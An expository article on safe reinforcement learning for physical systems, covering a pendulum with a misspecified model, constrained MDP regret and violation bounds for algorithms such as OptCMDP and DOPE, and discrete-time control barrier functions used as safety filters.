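# Safe reinforcement learning with control-theoretic guarantees and regret bounds

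## Learning to control a system whose dynamics are partly unknown

Safe reinforcement learning studies how a machine can improve its behaviour by trial and error without causing harm. It joins two older fields. Reinforcement learning supplies algorithms that improve a controller from experience, and control theory supplies proofs that a controller keeps a physical system within set limits. This matters most for robots, vehicles and aircraft, where a failed trial can break equipment or injure someone and where nobody has exact equations for the machine. Researchers judge a method by how reliably the machine stays within its limits while it learns, and by how much performance it loses by having to learn. They usually measure that loss as regret, the gap between the learner's total performance and that of the best policy someone could have chosen with full knowledge of the machine.

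### A pendulum with the wrong numbers

A rigid pendulum with a motor at its pivot illustrates most of the vocabulary. The motor has to keep the pendulum upright, but gravity topples it if it leans even slightly. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022) simulated this system in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*. The pendulum's mass and length are both 1, but its designer believes that both are 1.8.

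The state, written x, is the information needed now to predict what happens next. For the pendulum it consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular speed ω, so the state dimension n is 2. The input u is what the controller sets, here a motor torque between −15 and 15. A policy is a rule that chooses the input from the current state, which control engineers call a controller. The cost is a number assigned at every step. In this task it is mainly θ² plus a tenth of ω², which is smallest when the pendulum is upright and still. Reinforcement learning researchers more often speak of reward, which is cost with the sign reversed, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial comparing the two fields.

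The true pendulum moves from step t to step t+1 as follows, with g for gravity and Δt for the length of a step:

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + [ (3g / 2l) sin θₜ + (3 / ml²) uₜ ] Δt

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ωₜ₊₁ Δt + 0.05 cos(θₜ − 3)

The sine term represents gravity pulling the pendulum further from upright, and the term with u represents the motor. Luo and colleagues added the cosine term as a disturbance that is missing from the designer's equations. Near upright, it shifts the angle by almost three degrees in the same direction at every step.

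A little arithmetic shows what the wrong numbers do. To hold the pendulum still at a lean of θ, the motor must cancel gravity, which takes a torque of ½mgl sin θ. With 1.8 for both m and l, the designer computes 3.24 times the torque that is really needed, and a push meant to hold the pendulum throws it back through upright and out the other side. The same mistake also makes the designer too timid. By the designer's figures, the motor at full torque cannot hold a pendulum that leans more than about 70 degrees, whereas the real motor has three times the strength it needs even with the pendulum horizontal. (These figures use 1.8 for the length throughout. Luo and colleagues print the true length in the torque term of the designer's model, which is probably a slip, since they give the designer's length as 1.8.)

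Learning can proceed in episodes or in one uninterrupted run. A learning period consists of N episodes of H steps each. After each episode, someone returns the pendulum to its starting position and the learner revises its policy. An uninterrupted run lasts T steps without resets. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, switched from episodes to uninterrupted running when they built a physical copy of a popular simulated four-legged robot. The simulated robot returns to its starting position after a long run or a fall, while the physical one walks back and forth inside a circle so that nobody has to carry it.

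Resetting a robot between attempts can hide weaknesses in its policy. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) trained a small robot arm from human demonstrations to put a cube in a tray. The policy succeeded on its first autonomous attempt, but failed all five attempts that began where the previous one had ended. Every demonstration had started from the same home pose, and failures of this kind stopped once the arm returned to that pose between attempts.

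### Nominal model, model error and noise

Luo and colleagues write the dynamics, meaning the rule that takes the present state and input to the next state, as a sum of three parts:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + d(xₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

Here f is the nominal model, the equations the designer starts with. The model error d is the unknown difference between those equations and the true dynamics, and ε is random noise drawn afresh at every step. Subtracting the designer's speed equation from the true one gives the pendulum's model error in speed, roughly (6.5 sin θ + 2.5u)Δt. This error also enters the angle equation, along with the cosine disturbance.

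A learner can estimate model error from data because the error is the same whenever the pendulum returns to the same state and receives the same torque. More data won't help it predict noise, which differs each time even when the state and torque are the same. The cosine disturbance is learnable because it depends only on the angle, though someone watching the pendulum drift might mistake it for noise.

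Each step of experience yields one measurement of the model error. The learner subtracts the state the nominal model predicted from the state it observed, which leaves d plus noise. Without further assumptions, this measurement gives no information about the error at any other combination of state and input. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same split and assumes that the error is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast it can change as the state or input changes. Luo and colleagues assume more, namely that d is a weighted sum of r known functions, called features, and that only the weights are unknown. For the pendulum, the features sin θ, u and cos(θ − 3) would be enough, and the learner would only have to estimate their weights. This would not work if the designer left out the cosine. In their survey *Safe Learning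 in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) make the general point that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem.

Much of this work assumes that the nominal model is affine in the input: f(x, u) = F(x) + G(x)u. At any state, each extra unit of torque then changes the predicted next state by the same amount. The model can still be nonlinear in the state, as the pendulum model is because of its sine term. Luo and colleagues list wheeled robots, quadrotors, cars and two-legged robots among the systems that fit this form. With an affine model, a safety limit on the next state can often be written as a linear inequality in u, and a computer can solve a problem with such constraints at every step while the machine is moving.

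### What each field lacks

A reinforcement learning algorithm applies an input, observes the cost and the new state, and adjusts its policy so that inputs which led to low cost become more likely. Many such algorithms use no equations of motion, so the designer's figure of 1.8 does not affect them, and their data come from the real pendulum. But their early inputs are close to random, and without a model they cannot recognise a dangerous input before trying it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, conclude that such methods may violate safety in their early interactions and become approximately safe only after enough learning. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, make the stronger claim that violations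 are inevitable when the environment is completely unknown.

Penalizing falls in the reward does little to prevent them during learning, as Cheng and colleagues' pendulum experiment shows. They set a limit of one radian on either side of upright and used a reward that penalized the squared angle, speed and torque to keep the pendulum upright. They tested two standard algorithms, trust region policy optimization and deep deterministic policy gradients, and with both the pendulum went far outside the limit during learning.

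A penalty for falling affects the policy only after the learner has received it, so in the first episode the policy is the same whether the penalty is one point or a million. After a fall, the algorithm makes the torques that preceded it less likely in similar states, and a heavier penalty strengthens this correction. The pendulum can still fall in all the ways that have not yet occurred in training.

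Penalizing violations can make the trained policy safer, but it can also make it less accurate. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a weaving path that itself went outside the permitted lane. After each of ten training runs, they tested the policy in 1,000 episodes. With a low penalty for leaving the lane, 1.8% of episodes were safe. A high penalty raised this to 100% but roughly doubled the typical sideways tracking error, from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. On a harder task with a simulated quadrotor, 99.9% of episodes were safe under the high penalty, so the penalty did not guarantee safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects the idea that safety is just another term in the reward, because a violation can be both rare and catastrophic.

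In control theory, the engineer starts from the system's equations and proves properties of its behavior before the machine moves. A common tool is the Lyapunov function, which resembles energy. As Vernade and colleagues describe it, the engineer looks for a function of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, then shows that it never increases from one step to the next under the chosen policy. If it strictly decreases whenever the state is not at the target, the state converges to the target. Barrier functions, the main tool for keeping a system inside a safe set, rely on a similar argument.

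Such a proof holds for the machine only to the extent that the equations are accurate. For example, a quantity that always decreases in a model of a pendulum with mass 1.8 may increase if the pendulum's actual mass is 1. Luo and colleagues found that a planner using the nominal model violated the pendulum's angle limits even with a barrier function.

Control engineers have known about the problem of partly unknown dynamics for decades and have two standard approaches to it, which Brunke and colleagues review. In robust control, the model error is assumed to lie within a known bound, and the aim is to find a single policy that works for every error within it. For example, if a pendulum's mass and length could each be anywhere between 1 and 1.8, the controller's torques must be acceptable for every combination, although the real pendulum has only one. This usually reduces performance. Adaptive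 control adjusts the model's parameters during operation. It typically requires the form of the error to be known in advance, and the parameters are not generally guaranteed to converge to their true values. Safe learning methods draw on both approaches. They keep a nominal model and a bound on its error so that guarantees can be proved, and they use data to tighten the bound.

### Every trial has a price

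Sample efficiency is the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Inefficient learning uses extra computing time in a simulator, while on a robot it takes hours, wears out parts and requires human attention. Telrandhe and Sharma recorded these demands for their robot arm. In its first unattended session, which lasted ten minutes, the arm made 11 attempts and succeeded in six. Successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds, while those that ran to the 800-step limit took 48. Failures took up 56% of the time the arm spent executing its policies, and a person had to step in once. At 48 seconds each, a thousand failed attempts would take more than 13 hours, and a thousand is a small number by the standards of simulated training. Because these policies were no longer learning, the figures measure the demands of practice but not how much a learner would improve from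 it.

Good algorithms have made learning on hardware practical for some tasks. Lupu and colleagues taught their robot to walk from scratch in about an hour, using two quite different algorithms. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the SERL system learned assembly and cable routing on real robots in 25 to 50 minutes. But these robots can tolerate mistakes. The Open Ant, for example, is designed to withstand wear and be easy to repair, and its parts cost about $2,200. A fall by a full-scale humanoid robot can wreck expensive sensors, motors and structural parts, according to *SafeFall* (2025), which describes a method for softening such falls. Even ten falls during training may be too expensive for such a robot.

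Training in simulation avoids much of this. Yang and colleagues accept that where an accurate simulator exists, the learner can fail there without causing harm and doesn't need to explore safely, but they add that robotics and autonomous driving rarely have one. A simulator is another nominal model. *Physical Atari* (2026), which describes a robot platform built for long unattended runs, reports that even moving a learned policy between two bodies of the same design measurably changed its performance. Policies do often transfer, and Lupu and colleagues transferred some from simulation to their own robot. Simulation can therefore shorten learning on the real machine, but the learner must still learn there whatever the simulator gets wrong.

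### Three demands in conflict

A learner on a real machine must stay safe, gather information about the model error, and perform its task well. These goals can conflict, as the pendulum shows. Suppose the current policy balances well by pushing back in proportion to the lean, u = −kθ. For small angles sin θ is close to θ, so at each step the speed changes by about (a − bk)θΔt, where a and b are the true strengths of the gravity and motor terms. No matter how much data the learner collects this way, it can estimate only a − bk, not a or b separately, so it cannot predict what a different k would do. If the pendulum stays perfectly still, it cannot estimate even a − bk. To learn more, the learner has to deviate from its best current policy, which worsens performance. Large pushes are the most informative, but they are also the most dangerous to misjudge.

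Persistent excitation is the requirement that the data keep varying enough to identify every parameter, and dual control is the problem of controlling a system while learning about it. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, combine all three requirements in one problem for a quadrotor with unknown parameters. The aircraft must stay in its safe set for every parameter value still considered possible, it must narrow that range, and the total mission cost must stay below a set limit. They observe that robust planning alone ensures safety but does not reduce the uncertainty, so it remains overcautious. The usual alternative is to add an exploration bonus to the cost, with a weight that must be tuned. If the weight is too large, the mission cost rises, and if it is too small, the learner hardly explores. Many of these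 methods do not guarantee safety, whatever the weight.

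## What "safe while learning" can mean

A safety guarantee for a learning robot may limit the average harm, the risk at each moment, or the risk over a whole attempt. It may cover every attempt during learning, or only the final policy. Theorems about safe learning differ on all of these points, so two results described as "zero violation" can permit very different behaviour.

### Four ways to write the constraint

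In the pendulum example, Cheng and colleagues used a limit of one radian on either side of upright, so the safe set is all states with h(x) = 1 − θ² ≥ 0, where θ is the angle from upright.

Reinforcement learning theory most often limits an average. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and input, apart from chance. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost c, separate from the cost of doing the task badly, and a budget b for its expected total over the H steps of an episode:

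E[ Σₜ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ b

The expectation averages over the noise and over any random choices the policy makes. If c is 1 whenever the pendulum is outside its limit and 0 otherwise, b caps the average number of steps it spends there. Budgets suit harm that adds up over time. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which can draw a lot of power for a moment but must not empty its battery.

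A chance constraint at each step allows a risk δ one moment at a time:

P( h(xₜ) ≥ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ for every t

A chance constraint on the whole trajectory allows the same risk only once, for the entire episode:

P( h(xₜ) ≥ 0 for all t = 1, …, H ) ≥ 1 − δ

A robust constraint involves no probabilities. It names a bounded set W of possible noise values and requires safety whatever the noise does inside that set:

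h(xₜ) ≥ 0 for every t and every noise sequence ε₁, ε₂, … in W

Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the pendulum has a 1% risk of being outside its limit at each step. If the risks are independent, the chance of finishing the episode without a violation is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one violation is about 87%. But the risks may not be independent, because a fallen pendulum tends to stay down. A policy that loses control from the start in one episode out of a hundred, and never recovers, also has a 1% risk at every step, but it violates the limit in only 1% of episodes. A policy that swings past the limit at the same two steps every time violates it in every episode. All three policies average two steps outside the limit per episode.

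| Policy | Average steps outside | Highest risk at any one step | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 2 | 1% | 87% |
| Rare total collapse | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Two planned excursions | 2 | 100% | 100% |

All three policies meet an expected budget of 2. The collapsing policy has no violations in 99 of 100 episodes and spends all 200 steps of the other on the floor, which may be the worst of the three outcomes for an expensive robot. The policy that makes excursions violates both chance constraints. The policy that slips satisfies the per-step constraint but violates the one over the whole trajectory.

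A designer can satisfy one kind of safety constraint by imposing a stricter version of another. The probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the per-step risks, so a per-step risk of 0.005% guarantees a trajectory risk of at most 1% over 200 steps, whether or not violations at different steps are independent. That probability is also at most the expected number of violations, so limiting the expected number of violating steps to 0.01 per trajectory also keeps the trajectory risk within 1%.

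### Why Gaussian noise rules out certainty

Engineers often model noise as Gaussian, so large values are rare but no value is impossible. The pendulum's next angle is then a predicted angle plus a random draw. Even if the controller could make the predicted angle exactly upright, the draw could still exceed one radian. Whatever torque the controller applies, the probability of a violation at each step never falls below a fixed positive level, so a violation becomes almost certain if the run goes on long enough.

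The controller can reduce the risk of crossing a limit by keeping the predicted angle further inside it. Holding that risk to 1% at a single step takes a margin of 2.33 standard deviations of the noise. Holding it to 0.005% per step, which keeps the total over the 200-step trajectory to at most 1%, takes 3.89 standard deviations, only about one and a half more.

For this reason, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, use a chance constraint at each step. They study a constrained linear regulator with Gaussian noise, whereas earlier researchers assumed bounded noise and used robust constraints. Their controllers set the input in proportion to the state, so unbounded noise makes the input unbounded too, and the actuator limits also become chance constraints.

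Assuming that extreme noise never occurs makes safety certain only if the assumption is true. Suppose an engineer sets W to three standard deviations on either side of zero, but the noise is actually Gaussian. Only 0.27% of draws fall outside W, but 42% of 200-step episodes contain at least one such draw, and the robust guarantee does not cover those episodes.

### Every episode, the final policy, or the total

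The constraints so far describe a single policy, whereas a learner uses a different one in each of N episodes. The weakest guarantee covers only the policy returned at the end, which is enough when the learning happens in a simulator. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study this guarantee for systems with S states, A inputs and episodes of length H, where S and A are finite. Their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to return a policy that performs within ε of the best and exceeds the budget by at most ε. No algorithm can improve on this order, even without a safety constraint. If the returned policy must not exceed the budget at all, the number rises to SAH⁵/(ε²Γ²), where Γ is the largest amount by which any policy can stay under the budget. When Γ is a tenth of H, that is a hundred times as many episodes.

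On a real machine the attempts themselves matter. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, allowed the learner to exceed its budget but limited the total excess. Writing C(πₖ) for the expected safety cost of the policy in episode k, the total violation is

Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − b), summed over the N episodes

The proven bound on the learner's total budget violation grows sublinearly, in proportion to √N, where N is the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the bound on the total and halves the bound on the average per episode. The average violation therefore shrinks toward zero, but the total can still grow without limit.

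Without the max in the formula, an episode under budget cancels one over budget. With a budget of 2, a learner that alternates between policies costing 0 and 4 would have a total violation of zero, whereas the formula counts a violation of 2 in every second episode. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that such oscillation occurs in practice. Regret needs the same treatment, because a learner that breaks the budget can outperform a comparator policy that has to respect it. Efroni and colleagues could exclude cancellation for only two of their four algorithms. The other two were primal-dual methods, which put a penalty weight on the safety cost and raise it when the learner goes over budget. The weight changes in small steps, so the learner may run several bad policies before the weight is high enough.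 Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first sublinear bounds for a primal-dual method without cancellation. They note that earlier sublinear bounds for such methods established safety only for the final policy, a mixture of the policies used during learning.

The strictest promise is that C(πₖ) ≤ b in every episode. In the literature this is usually what "zero violation" means.

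### From few violations to none

Efroni and colleagues' first algorithm, OptCMDP, relies on optimism alone, which is not enough to keep that promise. It assumes only that some safe policy exists. After each episode it forms a confidence set of all models consistent with the data, then picks the model and policy that together give the lowest task cost within the budget. A linear program can find the best policy, which keeps the computation manageable, because both expected costs are linear in the probabilities of visiting each state and applying each input. But the policy is only guaranteed to meet the budget in the chosen model, which may be more favourable than the true system, so the policy can exceed the budget when it is applied.

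*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) removes the violations with an extra assumption, that the learner starts with a fallback policy whose expected safety cost is known and is below the budget by a margin γ. To keep each policy within budget, the algorithm, OptPess-LP, inflates its estimate of the safety cost wherever it has little data. It runs the fallback until the inflated estimate of the fallback's cost exceeds its true cost by less than γ/2. From then on, it considers every policy whose inflated cost is within budget and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate, which makes it explore.

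If the learner knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what that policy's constraint cost is, their second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however long learning lasts. In this total, staying under the limit at some times can offset violations at others.

Too much pessimism can make an algorithm impractical. When Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP in *DOPE*, it used the fallback for long stretches, and its regret grew linearly for a large number of episodes. Their own algorithm, also named DOPE, adds optimism about the transition probabilities so that it still explores while being cautious about safety. It had lower regret in their simulations and a better regret bound, under the same assumption about the fallback. Yu and colleagues further tightened the safety estimates in DOPE+.

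The table gives the leading term of each regret bound, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Known beforehand | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | A safe policy exists | H² S √(AN) | H² S √(AN) |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | Fallback and its cost | H³ S¹·⁵ √(AN) / γ | None |
| DOPE (2021) | Fallback and its cost | H³ S √(AN) / γ | None |
| DOPE+ (2024) | Fallback and its cost | H²·⁵ S √(AN) / γ | None |
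| OPSE-LCMDP (2025) | Fallback, its margin and r features | H⁴ r²·⁵ √N / γ | None |
| MA-OPS (2026) | Fallback and a cap on its cost | H³ S √(AN) / Γ | None |

All of these bounds grow as √N, so avoiding violations does not change the rate at which average regret falls. It mainly adds a division by a margin to the bounds. When γ is proportional to H, the DOPE+ bound has the best possible dependence on H, since H¹·⁵√(SAN) is a lower bound on regret even without constraints.

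These formulas describe how regret grows and are not forecasts. If a pendulum's angle and speed are divided into 100 values each, with ten possible torques and 200 steps per episode, regret can never exceed H = 200 per episode. The OptCMDP formula drops below that limit only after about 40 trillion episodes. The formula for Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, uses the number r of known features instead of the number of states, which makes large problems tractable. However, the method requires transition probabilities to be linear in those features, and it handles only one constraint and a fixed starting state.

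The regret bounds of the earlier methods stay large, however many episodes are run, if the fallback is only just within budget. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) addresses this with MA-OPS, which first searches, without exceeding the expected budget, for a policy whose margin is at least half of Γ, and uses that policy as its new fallback. The search adds regret proportional to 1/(γΓ), which does not grow with N. Zuo and Stradi allow the task cost to change arbitrarily between episodes, and prove a matching lower bound in N, γ and Γ for that setting.

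### What "zero violation" still permits

Zuo and Stradi's search shows how much an expected budget leaves open. At the start of an episode, MA-OPS chooses at random between the fallback and a policy it wants to learn about. If the fallback costs at most β and the new policy at most w, where w is above the budget b, it runs the fallback with probability

λ = (w − b) / (w − β)

With a budget of 2, a fallback that costs 1 and a new policy that might cost 11, λ is 0.9. The average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, exactly on budget. But in one episode out of ten, the machine follows a policy that may cost more than five times the budget. The first policy that MA-OPS tries chooses inputs uniformly at random, and the algorithm treats that policy's cost as the maximum possible. With 200-step episodes and the same budget, it would run the random policy about once in 199 episodes. Going over budget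 occasionally may be acceptable for a delivery service's fuel consumption, but random torques would topple a humanoid robot.

"Zero violation" also holds only with high probability. In these theorems, there is a small probability, such as 1%, that the data mislead the learner about the true model. In the other 99% of learning runs, every policy the learner uses has an *expected* cost within the budget, but individual episodes can still exceed it.

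With a very small budget, the limit on the expectation also limits the risk of any violation, as in the example of 0.01 steps. But the fallback's margin γ cannot exceed the budget, because safety costs are not negative. With a budget of 0.01, γ is at most 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies the bounds by at least 100. A designer who wants to rule out crashes altogether would need a budget of zero, but then no policy has a margin and the theorems do not apply.

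### Safe under every plausible model

A learner that knew the true model could simply check a policy against it. Since it doesn't, a guarantee is useful only if it holds for every model that might be true. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, states this for a chance constraint on the whole trajectory:

P_M( h(xₜ) ≥ 0 for all t ) ≥ 1 − δ for every model M that is plausible at the start

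The same policy must satisfy all of these inequalities, but it can react to what it observes. It may eventually apply an input that would be unsafe under some model M, provided that data generated by M would lead it to violate safety with probability at most δ. If δ is zero, the noisy data must rule M out completely before the policy can apply that input. Pessimism in OptPess-LP and DOPE serves the same purpose. So does the worst-case cost estimate in SOOPER, an algorithm with an expected budget from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026).

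Whether an input is safe also depends on whether safe inputs will remain available later. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for finite systems by working backwards from the last step. An input is safe if its expected safety cost is below a threshold and every state it can lead to has a safe input. An input that could lead to a state with no safe input is therefore unsafe, however unlikely that state is. The algorithm has to discover such states by experience. It needs a starting state from which a safe policy exists, but no fallback, and it keeps the total violation, counted without cancellation, to order √N.

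Saligrama's example of a device that heats up combines both requirements. Each command u uses up wu² of a limited thermal reserve, where w is the device's unknown wear. The controller can always switch to zero, so it has a safe way to continue as long as the reserve lasts. If the reserve is 10 and w could be as high as 2, the squared commands must sum to at most 5 until the controller has evidence that w is lower. This limit applies even if the device is new and w is zero.

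Speed causes the same difficulty for the pendulum. Suppose it leans 0.9 radians, still within its limit of 1, and is moving outward at 2 radians per second. Ignoring noise and the cosine disturbance, the real motor at full torque stops it within about 0.06 radians. In the designer's model, where mass and length are both 1.8, full torque barely exceeds the torque from gravity, so the motor cannot stop the pendulum before it crosses the limit. A learner that has not ruled out either model must keep the pendulum out of this state, even though the state satisfies h(x) ≥ 0 and the real machine could recover from it.

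## Barrier functions: how control theory keeps a system inside a safe set

A state within the limits can still lead to an unavoidable violation, so proving safety requires a set of states in which the system can remain. A set is forward invariant under a policy if every run that starts in the set stays in it. A set is control invariant if some policy makes it forward invariant using only inputs the machine can produce. Barrier functions reduce the search for such a policy to an inequality that a computer can check at each state.

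### The condition in continuous time

The safe set is again all states with h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory to a result that Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s. If time is continuous and the slope of h is nonzero everywhere on the boundary, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point. A continuous path has to cross the boundary to leave the set, and it can cross only where h is falling.

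Nagumo's condition applies only on the boundary. A policy that obeys it there and does as it likes elsewhere may have to change its input abruptly on arrival, which can make the machine chatter. Some earlier researchers required dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state in the set, but this is far too strict. If h is the distance to a wall, a robot could then never move closer to the wall than it already is. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used a condition between these two:

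dh/dt ≥ −α h(x), with α > 0

Far from the boundary h is large, so it may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h does and reaches zero at the boundary. Integrating the inequality gives h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) e^(−αt), which never becomes negative if the run starts in the safe set. (The general version replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.)

The function h is a control barrier function if at every state some available input satisfies this inequality. Any policy that always chooses such an input and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps the system in the safe set. The 2019 survey also gives a converse. If some policy can keep a closed and bounded safe set forward invariant, and h is smooth with a nonzero slope on the boundary, then h satisfies the general condition throughout the set. Requiring a barrier function therefore rules out no safe sets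 of this kind.

The inequality also helps when a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set. There h is negative, so −αh is positive and h has to rise, which brings the system back toward the set. An older type of barrier function, such as 1/h, can't do this because it grows without limit at the boundary and has no useful value beyond it.

### The condition in discrete time

A digital controller chooses an input, holds it for a short time and then chooses again. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended the method to such systems and applied it to a simulated two-legged robot. The derivative becomes a difference between successive steps, and the condition is that some available input achieves

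h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ), with 0 < η ≤ 1

Safety follows by induction. Suppose h(x₀) ≥ 0. If h(xₜ) ≥ 0 at some step, then h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₜ) ≥ 0. Applying the first inequality t times gives h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ h(x₀).

The decay rate η is the largest fraction of its remaining distance to the boundary that the system may cover in one step. Starting from h = 1 with η = 0.1, h is still at least about 0.35 after ten steps. With η = 0.5 it may have fallen to about 0.001, and with η = 1 the system may reach the boundary in one step. A smaller η makes the machine slow down earlier and gives the policy less freedom.

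Unlike Nagumo's condition, the discrete-time condition has to hold throughout the safe set, because a single step can cross the boundary from well inside. The proof covers only the times when the controller samples the state. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) point out in *Bounding Stochastic Safety* that safety between samples needs a separate analysis.

### A margin for noise

Gaussian noise breaks the induction, because no input can rule out a violation. Luo and colleagues restore it for an episode of H steps by adding a margin m. Write x̂ for the next state as it would be without noise. They require

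h(x̂) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ) + m, where m = Lσ √(2n ln(Hn/δ))

Here n is the state dimension, σ is the largest standard deviation of the noise in any component of the state, and δ is the permitted probability of at least one violation during the episode. L is the Lipschitz constant of h, so moving the state by a distance r changes h by at most Lr.

The margin comes from three facts. The first is a tail bound, which says that a Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ is larger than p in absolute value with probability at most exp(−p²/2σ²). An episode contains Hn such draws, one for each component at each step. Summing the risks of all these draws, a step known as the union bound, gives

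P(some draw exceeds p) ≤ Hn exp(−p²/2σ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving gives p = σ √(2 ln(Hn/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every component of the noise stays within p for the whole episode. A vector with n components of size at most p has length at most √n p, by Pythagoras's theorem. The Lipschitz constant converts this length into a change in h:

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ h(x̂) − L√n p = h(x̂) − m

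Combining this with the requirement on h(x̂) cancels the margin and leaves h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ), and the induction works as before.

With L = 1, σ = 0.01, n = 2, H = 200 and δ = 0.01, the natural logarithm of Hn/δ = 40,000 is 10.6, so the margin is 0.01 × √(4 × 10.6), or about 0.065. That is 6.5 standard deviations, compared with the 3.9 needed for the same risk when only noise in the angle mattered. Most of the difference arises because the proof allows for the worst combination of noise in all components at once.

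The margin grows slowly with the episode length H because H appears inside a logarithm. Making the episode a hundred times longer raises the margin only to 0.078, and so does making the permitted risk a hundred times smaller. The dimension has a larger effect, and the margin is 0.17 with 12 state variables, a common number for a quadrotor model.

At the boundary h(xₜ) is zero, so the requirement becomes h(x̂) ≥ m. The controller must therefore move the predicted state far enough inward to raise h by m = 0.065 in one step, and the machine may not be strong enough. When the pendulum is at rest at its limit of 1 radian, with h = 1 − θ and the cosine disturbance left out, the real motor at full torque can move the predicted angle inward by about 0.08 radians in a 0.05-second step, which is just enough. If the step is shortened to 0.02 seconds and the noise per step stays the same, the motor can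 move the angle only 0.013 radians, so no permitted torque meets the condition.

A weaker requirement is that h should not fall too fast on average. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) used Ville's inequality to bound the probability of leaving the safe set under this kind of requirement, even when the noise is unbounded. If the policy keeps the expected next value of h at least as high as the current one, and h can never exceed B, that probability is at most 1 − h(x₀)/B. This bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, it is 50% for a run that starts at h = 0.5 with B = 1.

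The 2024 paper replaces Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which also accounts for how much h varies. Suppose h has a standard deviation of 0.01 per step and never lands more than 0.05 below its expected value. From the same starting point, the bound over 200 steps is about 1%, and the controller never has to push inward by a fixed margin. However, the bound rises to 100% for a run that starts at the boundary, and Gaussian noise can exceed the 0.05 limit.

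### The safety filter as a quadratic program

Many inputs may satisfy the barrier condition, so it can be combined with almost any policy. A safety filter receives a proposed input u′, from a pilot or from a learned policy, and finds the nearest input that meets the condition:

minimise ‖u − u′‖² over the available inputs u

subject to h(x̂(u)) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ) + m

If u′ already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program when the constraints are linear in u. In continuous time, the barrier constraint is always linear in u if the dynamics are affine in the input. With a single linear constraint a·u ≥ b and no input limits, the solution has a closed form. If u′ violates the constraint, the filter adds the vector a(b − a·u′)/‖a‖² to u′.

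In discrete time the constraint contains h evaluated at the next state, so a curved h makes the constraint curved. Agrawal and Sreenath obtained a nonlinear program in general, and one with quadratic constraints under certain conditions. Researchers often assume that h(x̂(u)) is concave in u, because the set of permitted inputs is then convex and a solver can reliably find the nearest permitted input. A different choice of h sometimes avoids curved constraints. An engineer can write the pendulum's limit as one quadratic barrier, 1 − θ², or as two linear ones, 1 − θ and 1 + θ. The linear pair gives linear constraints if the model is affine in the torque. *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions with Application to Lane Keeping* (2020) constructs nonlinear barriers whose conditions remain linear in the input for some systems.

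A trolley on a one-metre track with a wall at x = 1 shows the filter at work. The input is a speed, and each step lasts a tenth of a second:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1uₜ + εₜ

Let h = 1 − x and η = 0.5. The trolley is at x = 0.8, so h = 0.2, and the policy outputs a speed of u = 2 metres per second. Without noise, the condition is 0.2 − 0.1u ≥ 0.1, so u can be at most 1. The filter lowers the speed to 1 metre per second, and the trolley moves to 0.9.

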